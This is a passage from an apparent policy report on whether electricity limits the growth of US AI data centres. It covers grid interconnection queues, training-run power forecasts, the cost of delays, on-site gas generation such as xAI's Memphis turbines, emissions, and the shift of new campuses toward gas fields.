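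The study would give each project a power allowance for each year from 2028 to 2032. Under the original timetable, developers would learn their allowances in spring 2027 and have to commit money soon afterwards, before ERCOT published a final transmission plan in the autumn. A company that met the July 2026 deadline could therefore wait almost a year to learn how much power it would get, and might wait until 2032 to receive some of it.

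Developers can shorten the wait by relying less on the grid. A site that builds its own power plant can deduct that generation from the transmission capacity it needs. A site may also connect before the utility has finished all the upgrades if it lets ERCOT cut its consumption automatically when local lines are overloaded. The offer of earlier power gives companies a reason to install turbines even if they intend to stay connected to the grid.

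On August 3 Governor Abbott interrupted the timetable by ordering an audit of the data centres in the process. ERCOT told the utility commission that it had paused the Batch Zero study, postponed the sorting of projects and stopped approving energisation for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. The last measure also affected sites near the end of the process, which might have had their buildings and equipment ready. In mid-September ERCOT was preparing to survey more than 400 data centres (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). Part of the wait for those sites was now due to the audit rather than a shortage of wires or power plants.

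FERC's Order 2023 covers power plants, not electricity users, but on June 18, 2026, the federal regulator ordered six regional grid operators to show that their rules deal properly with large loads, including those that share a site with a power plant. The order did not cover ERCOT, whose grid is outside FERC's jurisdiction. All six operators replied on August 17, according to Interconnection.fyi. California's operator had already circulated a proposal that would define a large load as a new customer of at least 50 MW on the high-voltage network and offer two kinds of flexible connection. It expected to send FERC a full version in November.

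Better rules can remove hopeless projects and stop them from delaying the others, but utilities still have to build the transmission lines. In mid-July ERCOT counted $55.5 billion of transmission projects in planning or under construction. Utilities had brought about $0.6 billion of new transmission into service since January and planned another $6.5 billion by the end of the year. At that rate, about $7.1 billion a year, they would need around eight years to finish these projects, and ERCOT was reviewing proposals for a further $22.9 billion.

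### What queue data leave out

Queue records don't show which data centres are for AI. ERCOT separates data centres from cryptocurrency mines and factories, but it puts a building full of AI chips in the same category as one that stores company files. The records for power plants also don't show who will use the electricity, so a new gas plant in the queue might supply an AI campus, a steelworks or homes.

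The queues are also a poor guide to where AI computing will end up. A company that applies in Texas, Ohio and Georgia for one data centre will be counted three times if the regional queues are added together, and will eventually leave at least two of them. Berkeley Lab's data give the county of most power plants but not their coordinates, and some of the dates needed to follow a project are missing. The laboratory has the withdrawal date for only about half of the projects that withdrew. In PJM, it has the agreement date for just 15 per cent of the projects that reached an agreement.

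Queue data omit projects that never apply, which is the most serious gap for judging whether scarce power is driving AI off the grid. Berkeley Lab's survey leaves out generators behind the meter, and a data centre with no grid connection has no reason to join a queue for large loads. The queues would shrink if many companies gave up on the grid and bought turbines, but they would also shrink if reforms worked or demand collapsed. Withdrawal records don't distinguish between developers that went bankrupt, moved to another state or decided to generate their own power. A site that stays connected may also appear smaller than it is, since a 1 GW data centre with 600 MW of turbines might request only 400 MW from the grid.

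Smaller sites are also missing, which matters more for governance than for grid planning. The threshold for large loads in Texas is 75 MW, about four times the power that a site with 10,000 H100 chips needs, so the sites that Koopmanschap and Barten worry about would not count. Even a data centre with more than 120,000 H100-equivalents could fall just under the threshold if it were as efficient as Epoch AI projects Google's Omaha site will be in 2028. That much computing power would have made it the largest in the world in September 2024.

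## Is electricity what limits the growth of frontier AI?

Long queues show that grid power is hard to get in much of the United States, but AI companies also compete for chips, equipment and towns willing to host data centres. Electricity is the binding constraint only if companies would build more when given more power and nothing else. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that they would. The evidence from 2026 supports the weaker claim that scarce power delays large data centres and changes where companies build them, but has not visibly slowed the industry as a whole.

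### How much power the largest training runs will need

The most detailed public forecast is *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute. It puts the largest training run in early 2025 at about 100 MW and projects growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. The largest run would then need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

A training run needs a certain number of operations. If the run lasts longer, fewer chips can do the work, and if the chips are more efficient, each operation takes less electricity. EPRI therefore calculates:

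growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

Training compute for frontier models has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. EPRI assumes that energy efficiency improves by 33 to 52 per cent a year. The lower figure is the average of two historical estimates, and the higher one adds a further doubling over five years from the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. EPRI also expects training runs to get 10 to 20 per cent longer each year. With the middle values, the power needed for a frontier training run grows by 4.2 ÷ (1.15 × 1.42), or about 2.6 times a year, which matches EPRI's central estimate.

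EPRI forecasts faster growth than the past trend of 2.2 times a year mainly because it expects the length of training runs to grow more slowly. Run lengths had been growing by 26 to 50 per cent a year, and many recent runs took around 100 days. A run of more than 14 or 15 months makes little sense, because a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and finish on the same day with a better model. But as EPRI acknowledges, a developer that can't lengthen its runs could accept slower growth in training compute instead of building a bigger cluster. Power demand would then grow more slowly too.

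EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply this much electricity. Epoch AI adds that such growth may not be feasible by 2030, especially at the upper end. The forecast therefore estimates how much power developers would want if they faced no constraints, so it can't show whether power will be the limiting factor.

It also covers only the largest runs. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 3 MW of power to train its V3 model, which matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on standard tests with about a tenth of the training compute. Such savings have not reduced demand at the frontier so far. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, every large American cloud company announced a substantial increase in AI investment.

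### How the forecast compares with 2026

Compounding EPRI's growth rates from early 2025 suggests that the largest training run would draw roughly 400 to 750 MW at the end of 2026. Developers seldom disclose enough about their latest models to show how much power a run used, so the best available check on this estimate is the size of the sites. Colossus 2 in Memphis can already supply 1,246 MW to its computing equipment alone. But Epoch AI lists three companies as its users, SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic, so a single training run may never have occupied the whole site.

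The growth rates also fall within EPRI's ranges. The record for single-site power has been growing about 2.3-fold a year, near the bottom of EPRI's range, and computing per watt by about 43 per cent a year, in the middle of its range for efficiency. Nvidia claimed a 25-fold gain in performance per watt for its previous generation on certain inference tasks, but EPRI calculated a gain of 62 per cent when it compared the chips' peak speeds. The tenfold gain that Nvidia claims for its new Vera Rubin platform, according to S&P Global, may therefore not mean a much larger jump in efficiency than usual. Each Rubin processor also draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, about twice as much as its predecessor.

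The sites now under construction would not keep up the recent pace. If the record continued to grow 2.3-fold a year, it would pass 2,800 MW by the end of 2027, but the largest site Epoch AI expects by 2028 is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW. That site would be large enough for the training run EPRI forecasts for 2028. A 4 GW run in 2030 would need a larger site, such as the 5 GW Meta plans for Hyperion, or several sites linked by a network.

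EPRI's forecast for the whole industry looks too low. EPRI assumed that AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of about 10 GW in 2025 and projected more than 100 GW by 2030. Epoch AI later estimated the total at around 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025. From that level, capacity would need to grow by only 27 per cent a year to reach 100 GW by the end of 2030, whereas EPRI assumed 60 to 70 per cent. Part of the difference probably comes from a low starting estimate, since EPRI described the data on current capacity as uncertain.

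### Why delay costs more than expensive power

Suppose a company can get power for a 1 GW site quickly, but only by paying an extra $50 per megawatt-hour, about a quarter to a third of the average American electricity price. Running at full power all year, the site would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours (1,000 MW for 8,760 hours), so the premium would cost $438 million a year.

The chips and buildings cost far more than the electricity. EPRI puts the cost of xAI's first Memphis cluster at about $7 billion when it drew around 150 MW, or about $47 billion per gigawatt. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, estimates that a building with its own power plant costs more than $20 billion per gigawatt, of which the plant is about $5 billion (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*). If the computers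 last five years and the building fifteen, they cost about $10.4 billion a year per gigawatt, excluding the power plant, interest, staff and repairs.

Recent contracts suggest a similar figure. Holbrook and colleagues report that OpenAI has agreed to pay Oracle more than $150 billion for two sites with 2.7 GW of computing power. If the contracts last five years, that would be about $11 billion per gigawatt each year, but their length may differ.

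The electricity premium is therefore about 4 per cent of the yearly cost of the chips and buildings. If the site were finished but had no power, each idle month would waste almost $870 million, about as much as two years of the premium. A company would save money by paying the premium for twenty years if that let it open one year earlier.

Lost sales could make delay even more expensive. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that 1 GW of computing can earn $100 billion a year, with gross margins above 90 per cent, when a leading developer uses it to sell access to its models. At that rate, a $5 billion power plant pays for itself in under 20 days. This is a best case, because if all 30 GW of the world's AI capacity earned as much, the industry would take in $3 trillion a year, far more than it does. Computers that are training a model also bring in no money until the model is on sale.

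A site that opens late doesn't lose all of that revenue, since it can still earn money afterward. A company can also reduce its losses by delaying delivery of the chips until the power is ready. But it can't get back the months in which a competitor had more computing, and chips it has already bought lose value as newer ones arrive. Even if the site would only have covered its costs, the delay would cost much more than the power. A government that can speed up or hold back a connection therefore has more influence over a developer than one that can only tax its electricity.

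### Can the American grid keep up?

SemiAnalysis argues that the US grid can't grow fast enough to supply new data centres. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) compare forecasts of demand from individual data centres with the spare capacity on each part of the grid and the power plants due to open. They expect new American data centres to add 21 GW of demand in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. The grid gains barely 15 GW of firm capacity a year, rising to a little over 20 GW by the end of the decade, and factories and other new users also need some of that.

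Firm capacity is the supply a grid operator can count on when demand is highest. A solar farm's firm capacity is lower than its full output because demand may peak when there is little sun. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues subtract peak demand and the operator's safety reserve from firm capacity. They find that the capacity left for new users was already close to zero in June 2026 and will be negative by 2027. They also describe utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later postpone it to 2029, often without penalty.

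They expect companies to generate much more of their own power, and they don't conclude that the AI industry will stop growing. SemiAnalysis has predicted this shift to self-generated power since 2025 and sells research on it, so the firm has a commercial interest in the subject. Outsiders can't check the private models behind its totals.

In a December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Epoch AI presented power as less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Ostrovsky made a similar case in July 2026. American electricity generation has hardly grown for decades, but neither has demand, and prices have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s, so slow growth in the past doesn't prove that the country can't build faster. Companies that can afford AI chips can also afford gas turbines, solar panels and batteries, so Ostrovsky expects power supply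 "probably" to keep up.

Data centres could also use less power at the few times when the grid is short of it. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the existing grid would have room for another 76 GW if data centres partly shut down at peak times to cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25 per cent. For a site that runs at full power, that is equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year. Even with annual sales of $100 billion, SemiAnalysis's figure, a 1 GW site would lose only about $250 million, less than the $438 million premium.

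Both estimates of spare capacity could be right. SemiAnalysis counts the capacity the grid can guarantee to customers who never reduce their use, while Ostrovsky's 76 GW is available only if data centres sometimes reduce theirs. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* similarly argues that the country has enough energy and that the difficulty is connecting so many new users.

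It is less clear how many data centres could cut back on request. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that many AI tasks can move to another time or place in response to prices. Ostrovsky concedes that if this were easy, companies would already be doing it. Training in particular needs high, steady power. Cutting back at peak times also would not help a site whose local line or substation hasn't been built yet.

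### Transformers, turbines and labour

Even well-funded developers have to wait for power equipment that isn't in stock. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, argues that private power networks need many of the same made-to-order parts as the public grid. High-voltage transformers have recently taken five years or more to arrive, and large gas turbines often take longer than that. Horton, who worked on energy policy for the British government, thinks solar panels and batteries could quickly supply a 100 MW data centre but not one of a gigawatt or more.

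SemiAnalysis has found the turbine shortage easier to get round than many people feared. Companies have turned to smaller gas engines, and the number of manufacturers with data-centre orders of several hundred megawatts rose from 12 to 22 in a year. OpenAI's 1.4 GW Shackelford campus will use more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each. In September, Holbrook and colleagues expected the campus to start very soon, while Epoch AI's data from the summer list January 2027 as the date for its first chips. If the campus runs reliably, it will show that a company can power a gigawatt site without large turbines.

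Transformers are harder to replace. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also blame transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers for late grid connections. Manufacturers are investing in new factories but hesitate to expand as fast as they could. Horton attributes this to an earlier boom, when American power companies added more than 200 GW of plants between 2000 and 2005 and the expected demand then disappeared. ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, closed factories and cut a tenth of its transformer staff.

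On-site power also needs fuel, permits and workers. Pipeline delays have held up Oracle's Project Jupiter, which is planned to have 1.3 GW of computing power. Permit problems also forced the project to switch to less polluting fuel cells. Holbrook and colleagues report growing labour shortages too, but give no figures for the resulting delays.

### Chips, memory and money

AI chips were still scarce in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Our latest work*. Production is rising quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second. Buyers without the electricity to run their chips would have little reason to keep ordering more.

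Demand for AI services appears to be growing even faster than chip production. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows 3.4-fold a year, while the amount of text they process grows about tenfold. The second figure relies on rough indicators such as Google's traffic, but if it is roughly right, AI companies would be short of chips even with unlimited electricity.

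Memory limits how much useful work each chip can do. To generate a reply, a chip must repeatedly fetch the model and a record of the conversation from memory, and its processors often sit idle waiting for the data. Long documents make this worse. Epoch AI estimates that the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens (word fragments) a second in response to short requests, but only 500 million in response to very long ones. Faster memory therefore lets a company serve more customers with the same chips, often with little extra electricity.

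The industry has kept finding money, although more of it is now borrowed. Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. It still thought finance was unlikely to be the next obstacle, based on a case study of Anthropic. Goldman Sachs expects the same group of companies to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, more than 60 per cent above its estimate for 2026. If projects open late, their owners will have to repay that debt with less revenue than they planned.

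### Local opposition

Local opposition may stop more projects than a lack of power does. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026), whose title quotes a Goldman Sachs banker, reports that the bank counted 86 projects cancelled or significantly delayed since January, 76 of them directly because of local opposition.

The count probably understates the effect of scarce power, since it would miss a developer that never announced a project after learning that the wait for a connection was seven years. The two problems also overlap. Residents object to higher electricity bills and to the noise and pollution of gas turbines, so a company that installs turbines to avoid the grid may face more opposition. New York state imposed a moratorium on new data centres in the summer of 2026, so more power plants would not help a company that wants to build there.

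### Less computing, later computing or computing elsewhere

There is little sign so far that the power shortage has reduced total investment. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $156.1 billion in the first quarter, close to the $155.1 billion it had predicted in February. On the same trend, spending would reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. These figures don't show how much companies would have built with unlimited power. Some of the money may also have gone to higher prices or to equipment that isn't running yet.

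Delays are easier to see. Horton cites an April Bloomberg report that only a third of the 12 GW of American campuses planned for 2026 were under construction. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues consider many such reports exaggerated, but in their own example a connection slips from 2027 to 2029. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can complete gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less, so a delay of that length could be as long as the construction of the whole site.

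In an industry growing this fast, delays in opening new sites also reduce how much computing is available on any given date. If the power capacity of the largest site grows by a factor of 2.3 a year and every large site opens six months late, the largest site running at any moment will be about a third smaller than it would have been without the delay. The industry would still reach each size six months later, so a government that wanted more time to prepare for more capable models would get it without having to act.

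A delay in one place also gives companies a reason to build in another. SemiAnalysis reports that many leading developers are planning self-powered sites of more than 5 GW in Texas, where permits for gas plants are easier to get. xAI put its turbines for Colossus 2 across the state border in Mississippi, where they could run for up to a year without an air permit. These companies changed their power source or state and still built very large sites. Moving abroad helps less, because the Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that American projects are still faster than those in most other countries, although limits on grid capacity, permits and political support are tightening.

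Scarce power has therefore mostly delayed AI computing and moved it elsewhere. It could still reduce the amount of computing after 2030, when the largest training runs may need more electricity than any single American power plant can produce. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a study of power, chips and data, found that training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until then, but limits might start to slow that growth soon afterwards. Electrical transformers ordered at the end of 2026 might not arrive until the end of 2031, so what companies and utilities order now will partly determine how much they can build then.

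## How many AI data centres generate their own power?

By October 2026, US data centres were running about 4.9 GW of their own gas-fuelled generators, and developers were building another 15.8 GW. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review story, credits both figures to Cleanview. Developers had announced more than 115 GW in all, of which less than a fifth was running or under construction.

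### Turbines, engines, fuel cells and batteries

Utilities prefer to build combined-cycle plants, in which a large gas turbine generates electricity and its exhaust heat boils water to drive a second turbine. These plants turn more than 60 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity, but take 24 to 30 months to assemble and test. Most data-centre developers buy smaller machines instead. The prices and delivery times below come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), published by SemiAnalysis.

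| Equipment | Size of one unit | Cost per kilowatt | Delivery | Cold start to full power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine (an adapted jet engine) | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 5–10 minutes |
| Industrial gas turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | about 20 minutes |
| Reciprocating (piston) engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | about 10 minutes |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | weeks to install | not published |

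Turbines have become harder to get since then. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues reported that manufacturers had sold out until after 2030. One buyer took over another's place in line for 16 per cent more than the original price, or 46 per cent more with all costs included. Engines are easier to buy because utilities seldom want them.

The smaller machines waste more fuel. Pandey and colleagues say combined-cycle plants are 50 to 80 per cent more efficient than single turbines, which implies that a single turbine converts only about 33 to 40 per cent of its fuel's energy into electricity. They also find that engines are more efficient than turbines when running at 50 to 80 per cent of full power. But Jenny Martos of Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks power plants, told Grist that engines are less efficient than turbines and generally produce more emissions. Fuel cells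 generate electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it, and convert roughly half of its energy. They emit little apart from carbon dioxide, which makes permits easier to get. However, they cost about twice as much as turbines, and their cells wear out in five or six years.

A plant that runs without the grid also needs spare generators. The American grid delivers power 99.93 per cent of the time, which leaves about six hours of outages a year. To match that, a plant must carry the full load even when one generator fails while another is out for maintenance. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a data centre that needs 200 MW, whose owner could buy nine 30 MW turbines (270 MW in total) or 26 engines of 11 MW (286 MW). Very large turbines need a bigger reserve, because each failure removes more power. A site that ran on a single 400 MW turbine would need a second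 one standing idle.

OpenAI's Shackelford campus in Texas will have 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computing equipment. Most of the difference is for cooling on the hottest days, and spare engines add 10 to 17 per cent.

Batteries protect on-site generators from rapid swings in demand. During a training run, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. At Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis data centre, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Such swings wear out turbine shafts, though on the grid the momentum of many spinning generators softens them. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to absorb the swings. Batteries can't replace on-site generators for long, since they usually store only enough energy for two to four hours.

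It is also hard to run an isolated data centre on solar panels and batteries alone. A circuit breaker trips when a short circuit makes the current surge. Turbines and engines can supply five to ten times their normal current in a short circuit, but solar panels, batteries and fuel cells can supply only about twice their normal current at most, which may be too little to trip the breaker.

### Bridge power, grid backup and off-grid plants

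The industry uses "behind the meter" and "off-grid" almost interchangeably, but the generators these terms describe can have quite different relationships to the grid. A bridge plant runs a site until the utility connects it, then usually becomes the backup, as has already happened at Colossus 1. In Virginia, Vantage Data Centers has run a site entirely on eight turbines since September 2025 because the utility could not connect it for many years, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Vantage still plans to join the grid. Bridge power suits training especially well because large clusters fail often anyway. xAI in Memphis and Crusoe in Abilene therefore saved money by omitting diesel backup and installing fewer spare turbines.

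Other owners want to keep their own plant as the main supply and use the grid as a reserve. Holbrook and colleagues have seen designs with expected outages of 9 to 88 hours a year without a grid connection, and a tenth of that with one. The connection can supply much less power than the data centre needs. In one of their examples, a 1,000 MW site has 1,200 MW of generators but may draw only 250 MW from the grid. If all its generators failed, it would have to cut its demand by 750 MW or find another supply.

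Google is installing 930 MW of turbines for an off-grid campus in Armstrong County, Texas. Some off-grid plants may also turn out to be temporary substitutes for a grid connection. Amazon has bought GW Ranch (Thomas 2026, *Scoop*), a West Texas site that will start without a grid connection, but told Cleanview that the site was "designed to transition to grid-connected service as interconnection timelines allow".

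Cleanview's totals include all these arrangements. In July 2026, a narrower list by Occam Edge, an infrastructure risk analysis firm, contained 12 projects that would rely mainly on on-site power. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) gives their combined capacity as 10.6 GW, about an eighth of Cleanview's total at the time.

### From announcement to electricity

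Cleanview has published three counts in 2026. The first is in *Bypassing the Grid* and the second is in an updated edition (Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*).

| Cleanview's count, 2026 | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 46 sites | 59 sites | over 100 plants |
| Total announced (GW) | 56 | 90 | over 115 |
| Under construction (GW) | – | 1.1 | 15.8 |
| Operating (GW) | – | 2.0 | 4.9 |

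The jump in capacity under construction probably reflects a change in Cleanview's method as well as new building. Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, wrote that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. Those increases would bring the June figures to only about 4 GW operating and 4 GW under construction. Cleanview now records every generator separately, so it may have found some that its June report missed. One of the largest plants now running, at Novva's West Jordan campus, opened with almost no press coverage.

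Other trackers report larger plans. S&P Global had found 130 North American projects by the end of March, with 186 GW of data-centre capacity. Martos (2026) counted 189 GW of gas plants in development to power American data centres, almost twice as much as six months earlier. Her definition is wider than Cleanview's because Global Energy Monitor also includes plants that are dedicated to data centres but not behind the meter. Estimates of the capacity already running in March were much smaller. BloombergNEF found 2 GW worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026), and a research arm of S&P Global found about 1 GW at six sites.

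At Shackelford's ratio, the 4.9 GW of generators would run about 3 GW of computing equipment, which agrees with Holbrook and colleagues' separate estimate for the end of 2026. Epoch AI put the capacity of the world's AI data centres at around 30 GW a year earlier, so self-powered sites probably have no more than about a tenth of the total.

It is uncertain how much of the rest will be built, but past projects give some idea. Michael Thomas, Cleanview's founder, says that about 30 per cent of proposed American gas plants have ended up operating, according to an Axios report cited by Human Progress. Berkeley Lab's figure was 17 per cent of the gas capacity in the interconnection queues. Applied to 115 GW, these rates give between 20 and 35 GW. The lower end already looks too low, because 20 GW is now running or under construction.

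A permit is weak evidence that a plant will be built. Holbrook and colleagues found that a Texas application for 560 MW of fuel cells cost $900 and was approved in under four weeks. In June, more than a third of Cleanview's total had permits, but hardly any of it was under construction. Fermi America described its enormous Project Matador as under construction, although satellite images showed no noticeable work for months. The project had no tenant, so the company could not raise the money to build it.

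Signed equipment orders are better evidence. SemiAnalysis counts 75 GW of binding orders for AI sites, of which about 20 GW came in the second quarter of 2026. But some of these will fall through too, and companies are already reselling turbines from failed projects.

Projects with money and a tenant can still be delayed. The developer of Project Jupiter, the Oracle and OpenAI campus in New Mexico, withdrew its first air-permit applications after the state received 7,155 public comments. It reapplied with a plan to use fuel cells, but the state's supreme court suspended those proceedings in August. The gas pipeline was due to open the same month but did not yet have an approved route. Holbrook and colleagues expect gas to start arriving in spring 2027 and the campus to have full power in mid-2028.

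### Could on-site power supply most new data centres?

In June 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast that on-site generation would power well over half of new American data centres from 2028. If annual additions grow by the same percentage each year from the forecast's 21 GW in 2026 to its 84 GW in 2030, about 42 GW will open in 2028, and more than 21 GW of that would need on-site generation. Developers would have to complete as much in that one year as Cleanview now lists in total as running or under construction. By 2030 they would have to complete twice that amount each year.

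The 75 GW of orders would be enough for 2028 and 2029, although some of that equipment will go to sites that open sooner. Factories would also have to expand. SemiAnalysis expects data centres to buy more than 50 GW of on-site equipment a year by 2029. INNIO, which makes the engines for Shackelford, plans to raise its total output from 3.5 GW in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. Bloom Energy, the main supplier of fuel cells, was aiming for 2 GW a year by the end of 2026.

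Gas may be harder to secure than generators. One campus, Nexus Hubbard, has contracted for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, enough for about 750 MW of engines. At that rate, the 21 GW opening in 2028 would use 4.2 billion cubic feet a day. The new pipeline for the power plants that will supply Meta's Hyperion campus can carry 1 billion cubic feet a day, and its owner expects to take 19 months from application to opening. The sites opening in 2028 would need about as much gas as four such pipelines can carry, and those opening in 2030 would need as much as another eight. SemiAnalysis also expects the data-centre industry to be short of 288,000 workers in 2027.

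Other forecasts are lower than that of SemiAnalysis, whose figures imply more than 90 GW from 2028 to 2030 alone. S&P Global expects on-site plants to serve 22 to 32 GW of demand by the end of the decade, or 26 per cent of new North American capacity. Enverus, an energy research firm, expects 62 GW, or about 40 per cent of additions through 2030, according to The Center Square.

Much of this gap comes from differing forecasts of how many data centres will be built. S&P Global's percentages imply roughly 85 to 120 GW of new capacity, Enverus's about 155 GW, and SemiAnalysis's about 235 GW. For 2026 to 2030 as a whole, SemiAnalysis's self-powered share would be at least 39 per cent, close to Enverus's. If fewer data centres are built, the share of power generated on site would also fall, because the grid could serve a larger proportion of them.

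Cleanview's June report estimated that on-site capacity would reach between 5 and 13 GW by the end of 2027. Even if it reached 13 GW, developers would have to add more capacity in 2028 than in all earlier years combined to meet SemiAnalysis's forecast. That is possible, because the generating equipment exists and the orders are large, but it leaves little time for delays from late pipelines or court cases like those at Project Jupiter.

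### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Until 2026, mainly one company, xAI, generated its own power for AI data centres. At the end of 2025, Pandey and colleagues wrote that every other major AI cluster in the United States ran on grid power. In June, xAI's two data centres near Memphis had 1,498 MW of turbines, three-quarters of the operating capacity Cleanview had found.

In 2024 xAI wanted electricity for 100,000 chips within months. To avoid waiting for new turbines, it rented truck-mounted ones from Solaris Energy Infrastructure and added 34 truck-mounted gas engines from VoltaGrid. Some of the turbines ran without permits, according to Newsroom America. Shelby County, which includes Memphis, eventually permitted turbines at the site. Axios reports that the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued over the Colossus 1 data centre, which has since connected to the grid.

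The Colossus 2 turbines in Southaven could run for up to a year without an air permit because Mississippi classed the trailer-mounted machines as temporary. Opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court. Holbrook and colleagues explain that the federal exemption for portable engines that stay on a site for less than 12 months covers only piston engines. Any turbine that burns at least 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, enough to generate about 1 MW of electricity, falls under a federal emission standard. The Environmental Protection Agency confirmed this in January 2026. Mississippi relied on a state rule, so the dispute is about whether that rule could excuse xAI from getting a permit.

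In March 2026, Mississippi's permit board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. The vote covered future operation and did not settle whether xAI had been entitled to run the earlier turbines. By then, Colossus 2 had been operating for five months. In July, Musk bought a company that supplies mobile turbines. The legal disputes over the Memphis campus were still going on in November.

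### The White House pledge and the case for the grid

Large data centres can raise other customers' bills if a utility spreads the cost of new lines and power plants across all its customers. In March 2026 Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI joined a White House pledge to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their data centres need, according to *AI Data Centers Go Off the Grid*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A company could honour the pledge by building its own plant or paying a utility to expand, so the pledge doesn't require data centres to leave the grid.

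Leaving the grid doesn't fully protect other customers either. Matthias Fripp of Energy Innovation, a climate-policy research group, told MIT Technology Review that greater demand for gas could raise prices for the roughly 60 per cent of American households that heat or cook with it, and electricity prices could rise as a result.

In *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers*, written for the clean-energy research group RMI, Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary (2026) argue that data centres should stay connected to the grid. They say it is cleaner and more affordable than private gas plants, and can connect data centres fast enough. They accept that waits of several years give developers a strong reason to build their own generators, and look for ways to shorten those waits.

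BloombergNEF estimates that all the planned on-site gas plants in the United States would emit the equivalent of 345 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035, 152 million more than if the same data centres used the grid. Grid power would still cause 193 million tonnes, partly because utilities are building gas plants for data centres too. In Louisiana, the utility that serves Meta has raised its plans from three gas plants to ten, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

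RMI has also proposed connecting data centres faster by building them beside existing gas plants, together with new solar, wind or batteries that could use a fast-track approval process. RMI calculates that such sites could serve more than 50 GW of new demand with 88 per cent carbon-free energy for less than $200 per megawatt-hour, and over 30 GW for less than $100. *Flexible Power Accelerates Data-Center Projects, Princeton Says* (Saul, 2025) describes a Google-funded study that modelled data centres that connect to the grid but switch to their own generators or batteries when supply is tight, so their computers keep running.

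Developers answer that they can't wait, because a month of idle chips costs far more than a month of expensive power. Amazon adds that GW Ranch will cover its own costs and won't raise bills for Texas families. Amazon also intends to use the grid eventually, so it disagrees with RMI mainly about what to do until then. BloombergNEF analyst Musfika Mishi warns that "temporary" gas plants may stay in use for a long time once someone has paid for them.

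The developers' argument is strong where a utility offers power in 2029 and a gas plant could be ready in 2027, but weaker if the private plant is late or unreliable. In July 2026 the turbines at an off-grid data centre in Virginia failed for 24 hours, and it ran on diesel generators while air quality was poor. The failure lasted about four times as long as total grid outages in a typical year. Axios also cites reports that the Abilene campus went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

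### Larger campuses near gas pipelines

Self-supply is moving AI data centres into new regions, where they are forming large clusters. Five states have 83 per cent of the on-site capacity in Cleanview's June report, with Texas far ahead. The leading states tend to be close to major gas fields and to have rules that favour fast construction. Bisnow's *Oil And Gas Hubs Are The New Centers Of Gravity* finds the fastest growth in places such as West Texas and western Pennsylvania, which had few data centres two years earlier and now have tens of gigawatts planned. According to Energy Central's *ICF Paper Shows Where New Data Centers Can be Sited Quickly*, the consultancy ICF likewise concludes that data centres can now be built fastest where gas pipelines have spare capacity.

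The planned sites are also much larger than existing ones. Those in the June report averaged 1.5 GW, while the 99 existing sites on Epoch AI's map can draw an average of about 0.2 GW. Developers exaggerate, and many of the biggest projects will shrink or fail. But Amazon had begun clearing land at GW Ranch by late July, and the permit there allows for 35 turbines that would deliver about 5 GW, a quarter of what all 99 existing sites can draw together. Microsoft and Chevron plan a 2 GW off-grid campus 30 miles to the west. Meta and the developer EdgeConneX are building gas plants within a few miles of each other in New Albany, Ohio.

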